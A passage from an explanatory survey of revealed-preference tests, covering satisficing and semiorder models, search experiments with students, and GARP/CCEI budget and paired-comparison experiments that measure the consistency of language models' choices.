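where ε is the smallest difference that matters. Suppose a house seller ignores differences of $500 or less, and receives offers of $15,000, $15,400 and $15,800.

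| Offers available | What the seller may accept |
|---|---|
| $15,000 and $15,400 | Either |
| $15,400 and $15,800 | Either |
| $15,000 and $15,800 | $15,800 |
| All three | $15,400 or $15,800 |

The seller is indifferent between offers of $15,000 and $15,400, and between $15,400 and $15,800, but prefers $15,800 to $15,000. If we record one choice from each pair, we may see the seller take $15,000 over $15,400, $15,400 over $15,800, and $15,800 over $15,000. No strict ranking can explain this cycle, even though the seller's utility function, the amount of money, is stable.

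Preferences of this kind are called semiorders, and they are testable. For example, if somebody prefers x to y and y to z, the utilities of x and z must differ by more than 2ε, so no fourth option can be within ε of both. If the person is indifferent between x and some fourth option, and between that option and z, Luce's model is wrong.

Van Rooij models a satisficer who sorts the options on each menu into the clearly good, the clearly bad, and the rest. He defines x as better than y if x is clearly good and y clearly bad when only those two are on offer. He proves that if the sorting is consistent across menus in certain ways, the resulting preferences form a semiorder. In his account, what counts as good depends on what else is available, and he finds a fixed standard of acceptability "rather uninteresting".

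Tyson's *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* (2005) also lets the standard depend on the menu. In his model, a chooser may overlook some of her own preferences when the menu is large. Suppose a lemon, a quince, a pear and an apple have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. When all four are available, she notices only that the lemon is the worst, so she would accept any of the other three. Without the lemon, the choice is simple enough for her to see that the apple is the best, and she will accept nothing else.

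This shopper violates contraction, which a maximizer never does, because the quince was acceptable on the larger menu but isn't on the smaller one. But her choices must still satisfy a strong form of expansion: if any option from a small menu is acceptable on a larger one, everything acceptable on the small menu must also be acceptable on the larger one. Tyson proves that his model, with preferences that she can always rank at some level of precision, fits exactly the choices that satisfy this condition and contain no cycles of strict preference between pairs. In principle, then, choice data can distinguish this kind of satisficer from a maximizer.

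The test requires a full list of what the chooser finds acceptable on each menu. If we see only one pick at a time, we can always say her standard was low enough to allow it. *Order-k Rationality* (Barberà, de Clippel and colleagues, 2019) makes single picks informative by fixing the standard in advance. It requires each choice to be among the best *k* options on the menu, where *k* may depend on the menu.

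For example, a theory might require a person to choose the better option from every pair, but only one of the best two from every menu of three. A person who takes the apple over the pear and the pear over the quince may then take the pear from all three, which a strict maximizer couldn't do. Taking the quince would refute the theory. Barberà and colleagues suggest finding the strictest standard that fits a person's choices, such as always choosing from the top 10% of options, and using it to measure how close the person comes to maximizing.

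### The CCEI as a noticeable difference

Dziewulski connects this literature to budget choices. Psychologists have found that people notice a change in a light or a sound only when it exceeds some proportion of the original. Suppose likewise that a consumer is sure to notice that one bundle is better than another only if it is the other bundle scaled up by a factor of at least λ. She may not choose the best bundle she can afford, but she never chooses one if she could afford λ times as much of everything in it.

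If λ is large enough, even contradictory purchases fit this description. Dziewulski shows that the CCEI is 1 divided by the smallest such λ (or, strictly, by the lower limit of the values that work). The fruit shopper's CCEI is 0.8, so her λ is 1.25. On Monday she could have bought 5 apples and 2½ pears with her $10, exactly 25% more of each fruit than in Tuesday's bundle of 4 apples and 2 pears. If she is sure to notice a 25% improvement, Monday's choice shows that she strictly prefers Monday's bundle to Tuesday's, and Tuesday's choice shows the reverse. If she is sure to notice only improvements of slightly more than 25%, neither choice shows a strict preference, and the contradiction disappears.

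The average score of 0.87 in the three-asset experiment corresponds to a λ of about 1.15. The score alone can't establish that people overlook improvements of up to 15%, since mistakes or changes of mind could produce the same score. But under the satisficing interpretation, any strict preferences that remain at the chosen λ must agree with the consumer's utility function, so an analyst can still learn something about the tastes of somebody who fails GARP.

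On ordinary budget sets, overlooking small differences has the same testable implications as satisficing, if the satisficer's standard may vary from one budget to another. Under Dziewulski's notion of satisficing, if a bundle is acceptable to a consumer, so is any affordable bundle she likes at least as much. As before, she must also never choose a bundle when she could afford λ times as much of everything in it. We can therefore also read a CCEI of 0.8 as measuring how far a satisficer falls short of maximizing.

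Choices from short menus can distinguish a satisficer from a maximizer who overlooks small differences. Suppose someone who always notices an extra dollar chooses a mug over a pen with a dollar attached, but chooses the pen alone over the mug with a dollar attached. If she is a maximizer who overlooks small differences, her first choice implies that the mug has higher utility than the pen, because the mug wasn't noticeably worse than the pen with the dollar, which is noticeably better than the pen alone. Her second choice implies the opposite, so she can't be that kind of maximizer, but she could be a satisficer whose standard changes with the menu.

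### Repeating the same choice

An experimenter can also offer the same menu many times and estimate the probability of each choice. *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice* (Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean, 2015) considers a satisficer with a fixed threshold and a fixed utility function, who looks at the options in a random order. Without further assumptions, this model can still fit any data. If every option meets her threshold and she sees the apple first 70% of the time, she takes it 70% of the time.

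They therefore also assume that every option on a menu has some chance of being the first she looks at, and that no two options have exactly the same utility. Suppose apples and pears are good enough, quinces and lemons are not, and she prefers quinces to lemons. The table shows one possible set of probabilities.

| Menu | Apple | Pear | Quince | Lemon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, pear, quince | 3/8 | 5/8 | 0 | – |
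| Apple, quince | 1 | – | 0 | – |
| Quince, lemon | – | – | 1 | 0 |

She sometimes takes the apple and sometimes the pear, depending on which she reaches first. She never takes the quince when something satisfactory is available. When only the quince and the lemon are on offer, she looks at both and always takes the quince.

Call an option *always sometimes chosen* if it has a positive probability on every menu that includes it. Aguiar and colleagues prove that choice probabilities fit their model if and only if they meet two conditions:

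- Any option that is not always sometimes chosen has a probability of either 0 or 1 on each menu.
- The choices satisfy the strong axiom of revealed preference, in a form that allows ties. This is Richter's rule against cycles that include a strict preference, with "sometimes taken" in place of "named as best".

A satisficer meets the first condition. She might see any satisfactory option first, so she has a positive probability of choosing it from every menu that contains it. If there is a menu from which she never chooses an available option, that option must be unsatisfactory. She chooses an unsatisfactory option only if nothing on the menu is satisfactory and it is the best option there, in which case she chooses it every time.

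Suppose instead that somebody always takes the apple when there is one, but takes the pear and the quince equally often when only those two are available. Under the model, she chooses randomly between the pear and the quince only if both are good enough. But then she should sometimes see one of them before the apple and take it, and she never does. Her choices refute the model, although a maximizer who likes apples best and is indifferent between pears and quinces would choose this way. If we also allow the satisficer to have ties among unsatisfactory options, the first condition disappears and only the strong axiom remains.

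The theorem does not separate satisficing from every kind of maximization. Aguiar and colleagues note that a chooser who maximizes the capped utility function, considering all the options, being indifferent only among her favourites, and breaking ties at random, would produce the same data as a satisficer. With choices from every pair and every menu of three, we can work out which options a satisficer finds satisfactory and how she ranks the others, but not how she ranks the satisfactory ones, because that ranking never affects what she takes.

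### Samples from a language model

If every option has a positive probability of being chosen from every menu that contains it, the data automatically satisfy both conditions, because no option is strictly revealed preferred to another. We can then explain all the choices by assuming that every option is good enough.

This matters for language models because a model assigns some probability to every possible next piece of text and normally samples its answer from those probabilities. Unless the software cuts off unlikely answers, every option on a menu has some chance of being picked. If a model picks the apple 999 times in 1,000 and the pear once, the theory could describe it as a satisficer that finds both acceptable and usually comes across the apple first.

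An experimenter sees only a finite number of answers. An option with a probability of 0.1% has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 100 repetitions, and about a 63% chance in 1,000. It may appear on one menu and not on another by luck, so whether a model seems to pass can depend on how often the experimenter asks. If the experimenter always takes the model's most likely answer, all the probabilities are 0 or 1, and the theorem reduces to the ordinary test for a strict ranking.

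A stronger assumption makes the theory testable even when every option has some chance of being chosen. Suppose the satisficer draws her search order from the same probability distribution for every menu and skips any option that isn't available. Then adding an option can't make her more likely to choose any of the others, because the new option can only be chosen in their place. If a model picks the apple 40% of the time when the alternative is a pear, and 50% of the time once a quince is added, it isn't this kind of satisficer. Aguiar and colleagues show that when every available option has some chance of being chosen, this version of satisficing is equivalent to random utility, a standard model of noisy choice, so passing the test doesn't distinguish between the two.

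### Watching people search

Because final choices reveal little about search, some economists have recorded the search itself. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin asked New York University students to choose among dollar amounts written out as sums, such as "four plus eight minus four". Everyone prefers more money, so the experimenters knew the correct ranking, but the students had to do the arithmetic to find it. The menus had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each sum had three or seven operations.

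In the ordinary version of the experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option in almost 38% of rounds and gave up an average of $3.12 per round, or 17% of the highest amount available.

Another 76 students faced 1,066 menus in a version that recorded their provisional choices. They could change their selection at any time for up to 120 seconds. Any payment for a round depended on what they had selected at a random moment, which they learned only after the round, so it made sense to keep the best option found so far selected at all times. The analysis of final choices left out the 94 rounds in which students didn't submit an answer before time ran out.

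| Options | Operations per sum | Missed the best option, ordinary version | Missed the best option, recorded version | Estimated threshold, recorded version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | 11% | $9.54 |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | 26% | $11.18 |
| 40 | 3 | 29% | 38% | $15.54 |
| 10 | 7 | 24% | 47% | $6.36 |
| 20 | 7 | 56% | 59% | $9.95 |
| 40 | 7 | 65% | 81% | $10.84 |

If the students examined one sum at a time and remembered the best, each new selection should have been worth at least as much as the one before. Between 82% and 97% of selections fitted this pattern, depending on the type of menu. Of the 76 students, 68 fitted it better than 95% of simulated students who switched at random. Larger menus made the students much more likely to miss the best option but had no effect on how often they switched to a worse one.

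Caplin and colleagues then estimated a threshold for each type of menu, using the 68 students who seemed to search in this way. Students who stop above the threshold and continue below it are satisficing. This rule correctly described between 78% and 90% of decisions to stop or go on, compared with 50% for stopping at random. Random stopping is a low benchmark, since the researchers chose the thresholds to fit the same decisions. A few students followed the rule very poorly.

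The recordings also helped rule out other explanations. If students had searched for a fixed time, those who found a good option immediately would have kept looking as long as the rest, but they stopped sooner. Caplin and colleagues then considered whether the students examined every option but got some of the sums wrong. They estimated how large the errors would have to be to explain the final choices. Even with those errors, simulated students missed the best option on the hardest menus only 44% of the time, compared with 81% for the real students. The simulated students also switched to worse options more often than the real ones did.

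Stopping at a threshold may itself be a way of maximizing, if looking at options is costly. Dean's lecture derives the best policy for somebody who pays a cost *k* to examine each option, and who knows that the values come from a distribution with density f. The searcher should stop once the best option so far is worth more than u*, where

k = ∫ (u − u*) f(u) du, taken over all values u above u*.

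The right-hand side is the average gain from looking at one more option when the best so far is worth u*. This gain doesn't depend on how many options are left, so the best threshold is the same for a menu of 10 options as for a menu of 40. The threshold is lower when options take more effort to examine.

The students did set lower thresholds for longer sums, but they also set higher thresholds for larger menus. In the ordinary version of the experiment, the estimated thresholds for short sums were $10.05 with 10 options and $16.38 with 40. The options were worth about $4 on average, with a few worth much more. For a student who cares only about the expected payment, the formula implies that she would give up about 32 cents to avoid checking a sum on the small menu but only 6 cents on the large one, although the sums were equally difficult.

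In the recorded version, the students should also have lowered their thresholds during each round, because later discoveries were less likely to affect the payment. Caplin and colleagues found no sign that they did. They suggest that the students were following a rule of thumb from everyday life, where people often don't know what is available and a larger selection gives them more reason to look around.

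## What have budget experiments on language models found?

Economists have given language models the same budget tests they give people, using typed instructions. Several models have scored higher than people on consistency, but some of these became much less consistent when the experimenter worded the prices differently or changed the answer format.

### Turning a budget into a prompt

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the first such experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They told it to act as "a human decision maker" and pick the solutions it liked most, explained the task, and then presented the budgets.

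The researchers gave the model 25 budgets with randomly drawn prices. For each budget, the model divided 100 points between two goods at exchange rates such as "1 point = 2 units of A" and "1 point = 0.5 units of B". An exchange rate is the inverse of a price, so here a unit of A costs half a point and a unit of B costs two points. If the model puts 50 points on each good, it buys 100 units of A and 25 of B. The researchers could then run the GARP test on the 25 choices and compute the CCEI.

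They described the two goods in four ways: payoffs from two risky assets, payments today and in a month, money for the chooser and for a stranger, and amounts of meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times and collected 10,000 decisions. They also asked three questions about the rules, 25 times each, and GPT-3.5 always answered correctly.

All these runs came from one model, so they show how steadily GPT-3.5 behaves. Unlike a group of 100 people, they are not a sample of 100 different choosers.

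### GPT-3.5 scored higher than people

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 347 people from a representative US sample. The table gives the mean CCEI for each kind of good. The last two columns come from variations on the prompt.

| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
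| Money for self or other | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the original prompt, GPT-3.5 had no GARP violations in 81 to 95 of the 100 runs, depending on the goods. The simulated random choosers violated GARP 99.9% of the time, so we can rule out random choice. But a fixed rule of thumb, such as spending the same amount on each good, would also have satisfied GARP.

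The utility functions that Chen and colleagues fitted to the choices give a hint about the rule. They used formulas equivalent to

α·aᵖ + (1 − α)·bᵖ,

where *a* and *b* are the quantities of the two goods, α is the weight on the first good, and a higher exponent *p* means that the chooser shifts more money towards whichever good is cheaper. For the risky assets, α is the weight on the larger of the two payoffs.

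| Goods | Weight α, people | Weight α, GPT-3.5 | Exponent *p*, people | Exponent *p*, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.618 | 0.508 | 0.335 | 0.488 |
| Money now or later | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.981 | 0.466 |
| Money for self or other | 0.735 | 0.512 | 0.330 | 0.520 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.583 | 0.501 | 0.386 | 0.491 |

People's choices depended on the kind of goods. They gave their own money much more weight than a stranger's. When choosing between payment dates, they put most of their points on whichever date paid better, which gave an exponent close to 1. GPT-3.5's weight and exponent both stayed close to 0.5 for all four kinds of goods.

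When both numbers are exactly 0.5, the formula means maximizing √a + √b, and the best choice is to divide the points in the same ratio as the exchange rates. If a point buys 3 units of one good or 1 unit of the other, the best choice is to put 75 points on the first and 25 on the second. GPT-3.5 could therefore have earned nearly perfect scores by copying a ratio from the prompt. The estimates can't prove that it did, but using the same numerical rule in every task would explain why its apparent tastes for tomatoes and for giving money to a stranger were nearly identical.

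### The same budgets in other words

In one variation, Chen and colleagues wrote the prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units". The budget sets were the same, so a chooser with stable preferences over the goods should have bought the same bundles. GPT-3.5's mean CCEI fell for all four kinds of goods. In the sharing task it fell to 0.698, and 88% of runs scored below 0.9. *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences* reports a mean of 0.60 for simulated random choosers in a similar sharing experiment, though scores from different sets of budgets are only roughly comparable.

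GPT-3.5 also responded less to prices with the new wording. With the original wording, the rank correlation between relative prices and relative quantities was −0.95 or stronger for every kind of good, so the model almost always bought relatively less of a good when its relative price rose. With the new wording, the correlation was close to zero for the risky assets and for money now or later. In the sharing task it was 0.267, so the model tended to buy relatively more of whichever payoff cost more, as the fruit shopper did.

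In another variation, the model had to choose from a list of 11 points on the budget line. Its mean scores fell to between 0.780 and 0.908, and it spent its whole budget on one good much more often. People were also less consistent in both variations, at least with the risky assets and the dated payments, but their scores fell less than GPT-3.5's. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, from 0 to 1 had little effect on the scores of the valid answers but raised the share of invalid ones to 9.8%. Giving the decision maker an age, sex, ethnicity or level of education had no detectable effect.

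Chen and colleagues speculate that an unfamiliar format makes GPT-3.5 fall back on phrases common in its training text. "50-50 split" would draw it to the midpoint, and "all or nothing" to the first or last option on a list. This can't be the whole explanation, because these habits would satisfy GARP if the model followed them as fixed rules. They lower the score only if the model follows them in some rounds and not in others, or switches between the two ends of the list without regard to price.

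A short list can also cause violations by itself, because the bundle that a maximizer would have bought may not be on it.

### Newer and larger models

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the asset and sharing tasks with four other models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are large, while the versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 had only 8 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In the standard version of the tasks, the models received one budget at a time, with the earlier questions and answers still in view. In a second version, they received all 25 budgets in a single prompt, and in a third, they chose from a list of 21 options. Each mean in the table comes from 100 runs.

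| Model and task | One at a time | All in one prompt | 21 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, assets | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o, sharing | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3, assets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, sharing | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assets | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sharing | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, assets | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
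| Qwen2.5 7B, sharing | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

The answer format, which had lowered GPT-3.5's scores two years earlier, barely affected the two large models but still affected the small ones. The large models' near-perfect scores show that a list of 21 options doesn't force a consistent chooser into violations. Wang and colleagues didn't test the change in price wording that had caused GPT-3.5's largest drop, so it may still lower the scores of larger models.

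A score of 1.000 leaves no room to detect further improvement, and these tests are easier than they could be. Because they use only two goods, they can't separately test whether a model's preferences are transitive. Andrews expects tests with more goods and more budgets to reveal more, and such tests are easy to run because a model, unlike a volunteer, doesn't get tired.

### Does a professional role make a model less consistent?

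*Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1-mini as a biotechnology expert, an economist and a "basic" agent. Each role faced 25 two-good budgets, repeated 100 times. The basic agent averaged 0.916 in one set of runs and 0.850 in another, while the economist averaged 0.298 and the biotechnology expert 0.127. Wen concludes that specialists put their field's priorities, such as biosafety, ahead of economic rationality.

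That explanation doesn't fit what GARP measures, because an expert who always spent 90% of the budget on the safer product would have unusual priorities and still get a perfect score. To score 0.127, a chooser has to make strongly contradictory purchases, such as spending everything on the more expensive good when it costs eight times as much as the other, and doing the same when the prices are reversed. Random choosers averaged 0.60 in the physician study, so a score this low suggests a systematic cause, perhaps a strange rule or an error in how the software recorded the answers.

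There are other reasons to be cautious about Wen's figures. Wen gives GPT-3.5 a mean of 0.873 and attributes it to Chen and colleagues, but they reported at least 0.997 for their main experiment. Wen also counts 99 GARP violations for the basic agent in the first set of runs and 88 for the biotechnology expert, so which agent was less consistent depends on which of the two measures is used.

Wang and colleagues assigned their four models a range of personas, including occupations with lists of typical duties, and found no significant effect on the CCEI in any of 112 comparisons. The same personas often changed what the models did in other games, such as how much money they gave away. A role may therefore change which preferences a model expresses without making its choices less consistent. Wen used a different model and started each round in a fresh conversation, while Wang and colleagues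 left earlier answers in view. Either difference might explain part of the disagreement between their results. Wen's result is a good reason to repeat the experiment, but it doesn't yet support a conclusion about specialists.

### Budgets made of moral opinions

In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) tested 39 models on moral questions, using data from October 2024. Each model rates its agreement, from 0 to 5, with five statements about lying to spare someone's feelings, leaving moral decisions to machines, using personal data without consent, risking harm to a few people to save many, and restricting freedom for the good of society. A set of five ratings takes the place of a bundle of goods.

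Seror creates a budget by giving each rating a price. In one round, for example, a point of agreement with the first statement costs 2, a point of agreement with any other costs 1, and the total must be 12. The ratings (1, 3, 3, 2, 2) fit this budget exactly. Because more agreement isn't always better, other rounds charge for disagreement with some or all of the statements instead. There are 32 ways to choose which statements have a price on agreement and which on disagreement, and five ways to choose the statement with the double price, which makes 160 rounds.

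In each round, the model chose one of 100 randomly selected sets of ratings that fitted the budget. Even a perfectly consistent model might violate GARP, because the 100 might not include the set it ranked highest. Seror therefore compared each model's CCEI with those of 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same lists. A model passed at the 5% level if no more than 5% of the random choosers had a CCEI at least as high.

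Versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet were the only two of the 39 models to pass at the 1% level. Five more passed at the 5% level and two more at the 10% level. The other 30 passed at none of these levels. Some models picked "Option 1" in every round, which amounts to choosing at random because the options were listed in random order. One Mistral model added a note that its answer was "just a random selection as I don't have personal preferences".

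If all 39 models had chosen at random, we would expect about two to pass at the 5% level, and the chance of seven or more passing would be about 0.3%. So some of the models were probably not choosing at random, but one or two of the seven that passed may have done so by luck. One of the seven was Llama 3.2 1B, which is smaller than most of the models that failed.

Passing this test is also a much weaker result than satisfying GARP. The lowest CCEI among the seven models was 0.333, which would be very low for a person dividing money between two accounts. Seror warns that the short lists push the scores down, and that the scores should be read as lower bounds on the models' consistency.

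Seror then fitted a utility function to each of the seven models to estimate its preferred ratings. The estimates were all between 2.2 and about 3.1, which Seror interprets as broadly neutral moral views. But the middle of the scale is 2.5, and the budgets are arranged almost symmetrically around it, so random choices would produce similar estimates. When Llama 3.2 1B could rate the statements freely, it gave every one a 0, yet its estimated preferred ratings were between 2.2 and 2.8. Seror suggests that the model may have censored its direct answers, but noise in the choices would explain the difference equally well.

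### Few tests of current models

Budget tests of recent models are scarce. Andrews's August 2026 review of the evidence cites three studies that apply GARP to language models' choices, one each by Chen and colleagues, Wen, and Seror. None tested a model released after 2024. The newest model in Wang and colleagues' experiment was a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the results as sensitive to the prompt, model, version and subject. It adds that nobody has run GARP tests on models trained with newer methods that make weaker assumptions about human preferences than standard training on human feedback does.

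Recent work has mostly used choices without budget sets. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) has models pick a portfolio from a menu by producing a single token (a small unit of text). *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* tests Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and two other models on pairs of gambles. Neither paper's results can therefore be compared directly with the CCEI scores above.

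### Rules for designing a budget prompt

Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 published experiments on language models and found little agreement on how to run them. From this review and their own results they derived advice for researchers:

- Use the model's default temperature and fix the random seed, so that others can repeat the experiment.
- Leave out personas unless the study is about them.
- Describe the payment scheme as one would to human participants, even though the model won't receive any money.
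- Include examples and comprehension questions, especially for complicated tasks.
- Ask one question at a time within a continuing conversation.
- Let the model write its own allocation instead of choosing from a list.
- Report how many answers were invalid.

These rules make a model's results easier to compare with people's. They also favour the formats in which small models scored highest, so a researcher who follows all of them may see a model's consistency at its best and miss how easily a change of format reduces it. To measure that effect, the researcher has to vary the format.

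Andrews goes further and counts contradictions between different wordings of the same problem as violations. By that standard, an experimenter would pool GPT-3.5's answers to both versions of the price information and test them as one record. He suggests keeping the role fixed within each set of choices. A cautious pensioner and a venture capitalist need not have the same preferences, so a model that plays both well would look inconsistent if we pooled their choices. The setting can change between sets, for example from groceries to retirement savings to the use of time.

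The two sets of advice conflict over memory. Andrews's proof that a perfect CCEI is almost never misleading assumes that each choice depends only on the current prices and income. In a continuing conversation, a model can imitate its earlier answers. People remember their earlier choices too, so the comparison with them is fair, but it doesn't show that the model would choose consistently in separate conversations. A researcher could test this by running the same budgets in one continuing conversation and in separate ones.

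### Consistency as a test and a training signal

Unlike most evaluations of AI systems, a GARP test needs no answer key or human judges, because it compares a model's answers only with one another. Andrews proposes using it, and similar tests, both to evaluate models and to train them. A program would generate budgets, collect the model's allocations and compute 1 − CCEI as a penalty. Training would then adjust the model to reduce this penalty alongside its other training objectives. A second model could search for budgets on which the first model's choices are inconsistent.

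By Afriat's theorem, a GARP test detects every failure to maximize a utility function in the data, whereas an improvised list of consistency checks may miss some in the same data. Researchers also don't have to specify the utility function in advance.

Andrews extends the idea to probabilities, using a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain. It should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Someone who sells it both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever the weather. De Finetti proved that a set of stated probabilities avoids such guaranteed losses exactly when it fits some probability distribution. The penalty is the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked, which here is 5 cents, since the seller makes 10 cents on two $1 tickets.

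A third test, based on a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function for money can explain all of a model's choices among assets. This test is stricter than GARP, as the Ellsberg example showed. GPT-3.5's high scores with risky assets therefore don't establish that it maximized expected utility. Andrews found no study that had applied the stricter test to a language model.

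His proposal is theoretical, and he stresses that consistency is not enough for good behaviour, since the utility function that explains a model's choices could be terrible. The function could also be trivial, because a model could reduce the GARP penalty to zero by dividing every budget evenly, without learning anything about prices or what anyone wants. Training would have to combine the penalty with signals that reward useful choices.

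Aguiar and Kashaev raise three practical objections. The penalty might interfere with training in unexpected ways, someone has to choose its weight, and studies of people have found that individual CCEI scores are unreliable. The last objection seems the weakest, because the scores were unreliable for distinguishing small differences between people, most of whom were highly consistent. A trainer can give a model thousands of budgets and only needs to know whether its choices are becoming more consistent. A more serious problem may be that the CCEI can depend on a single bad choice, in which case the penalty would reflect little of the model's other answers.

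### Learning to predict consistent choosers

Aguiar and Kashaev used GARP in training Amazon's Chronos-2, a model that forecasts sequences of numbers and makes no choices of its own. They trained it further on the purchases of artificial consumers who satisfy GARP, so that it would learn how the demand for one good changes with the prices of all the others.

They then gave it the first 35 choices of each of the 154 people in the three-asset experiment, along with the prices each person would face next, and had it predict what they would buy. The extra training reduced the error by 31% for the next choice, as mentioned earlier, and by 17% to 18% on average over the next 5, 10 or 15 choices. Over ten choices, the predictions improved for 121 people and got worse for 33. Since most of the 154 violated GARP, the training must have improved predictions for many inconsistent people too.

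Forecasts were more accurate for people with a higher CCEI (correlation 0.456). Aguiar and Kashaev don't consider this correlation strong enough to justify using the score to decide which people the trained model should be used for.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from GARP. The artificial consumers also always spent exactly 100, as the real participants did, and the original Chronos-2 may not have accounted for that constraint. Aguiar and Kashaev compared their trained model with the original and with random guesses that fitted the budget, but they didn't train another copy on artificial consumers who spent 100 and chose at random. That comparison would have separated the benefit of learning about consistent preferences from the benefit of learning about budgets.

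## What have tests with menus and paired comparisons found?

Most recent tests of language models' preferences set no budget and offer two options at a time. The options can be anything that can be described in a sentence, from a coffee mug to a change in the law, so one experiment can cover hundreds. In several of these tests, a single ranking predicted a model's choices well. Researchers disagree about whether more capable models have more coherent preferences, and about whether the rankings affect anything else the models do.

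### From paired choices to a utility scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The model had to answer "A" or "B". Because a model may change its answer when the question is repeated or the options swap places, the researchers asked each question 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each option.

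They then fitted a utility scale to these win rates. Each option has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which describes how much its utility varies from one occasion to the next. Whichever option has the higher utility at that moment wins, so the probability that x beats y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This is called a Thurstonian model, after the psychologist Louis Thurstone.

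Suppose every variance is 1/2, which makes the square root 1. If a model chooses the apple over the pear 84% of the time, and the pear over the quince 84% of the time, each gap in average utility is 1. The gap between the apple and the quince is then 2, so the model should choose the apple over the quince 98% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, no scale of this kind can match all three figures, even with unequal variances, and the computer can only find the closest fit. The gaps between utilities matter here because they determine how often each option wins, whereas in Afriat's theorem only the order of the utilities mattered.

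Researchers test how well the scale describes a model by fitting the scale to only some of the pairs. They then calculate the share of the remaining pairs in which the model usually picked the option with the higher average utility.

Another measure is the share of option triples whose pairwise choices form a cycle. Three options make three pairs, and two possible answers to each pair give 2³ = 8 patterns. Six of these match a strict ranking of the options and the other two are cycles, so random answers produce a cycle 25% of the time.

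A chooser with a perfectly good ranking can also produce cycles if it sometimes picks the lower-ranked option. If it picks the higher-ranked one with probability *q* in every pair, the probability of a cycle is

q²(1 − q) + q(1 − q)² = q(1 − q).

This is 25% when *q* is 0.5, 9% when it is 0.9 and 1% when it is 0.99. So a model with fewer cycles than another may have better-ordered preferences, or it may just answer more decisively.

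### Coherence and capability in 23 models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models on 500 outcomes. The outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they asked each model to compare only about 9,000, using a program that tried to select the most informative ones.

The fitted scales predicted held-out choices better for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.756. More capable models also answered more decisively, and the share of cycles fell below 1% for the largest models.

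The conference version of *Utility Engineering* applies the same procedure to random answers, and the table compares the results with GPT-4o's. The paper reports cycles as logarithms. The last row gives them as percentages, assuming the logarithms are base 10.

| Measure | Random answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Held-out choices predicted | 50.3% | 92.0% |
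| Cycles among three options | 33% | 2.5% |

Random answers look slightly confident because 20 coin tosses seldom split evenly. An even split happens about 18% of the time, and how these ties are treated may explain why the share of cycles is 33% rather than 25%.

GPT-4o was clearly not answering at random, but as with budgets, a simple rule could produce choices as consistent as those based on a considered set of values. A model that scored each sentence by how pleasant it sounded and picked the higher-scoring one would fit a utility scale almost perfectly.

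Two further results suggest that the scales are more than a summary of the answers. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. The researchers also trained simple linear formulas to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. These formulas predicted choices little better than chance for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but nearly as well as the fitted scale for a 70-billion-parameter one.

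All the outcomes were hypothetical, so Mazeika and colleagues describe their method as measuring mainly *stated* preferences, rather than preferences revealed by choices with consequences.

### One hundred ladders

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of options. They ask whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new options. For example, a model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

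The researchers started from statements in the *Utility Engineering* list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming seven-step ladders. For example, a generator might range from poor to excellent. GPT-5.5 then checked the ladders, and the researchers kept the 100 that passed all their checks. One check required GPT-5.5 to put the shuffled steps back in exactly the right order.

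Ajayi and colleagues compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, again asking about each pair 20 times. Each combination of a ladder and a statement gives a curve of seven win rates, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. They call a curve *strictly monotone* if no win rate is lower than the one before it. A curve with win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75 and 0.90 fails because it dips from 0.50 to 0.48.

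Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves were strictly monotone, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time, so the failures don't seem to come from confusion about which step is better.

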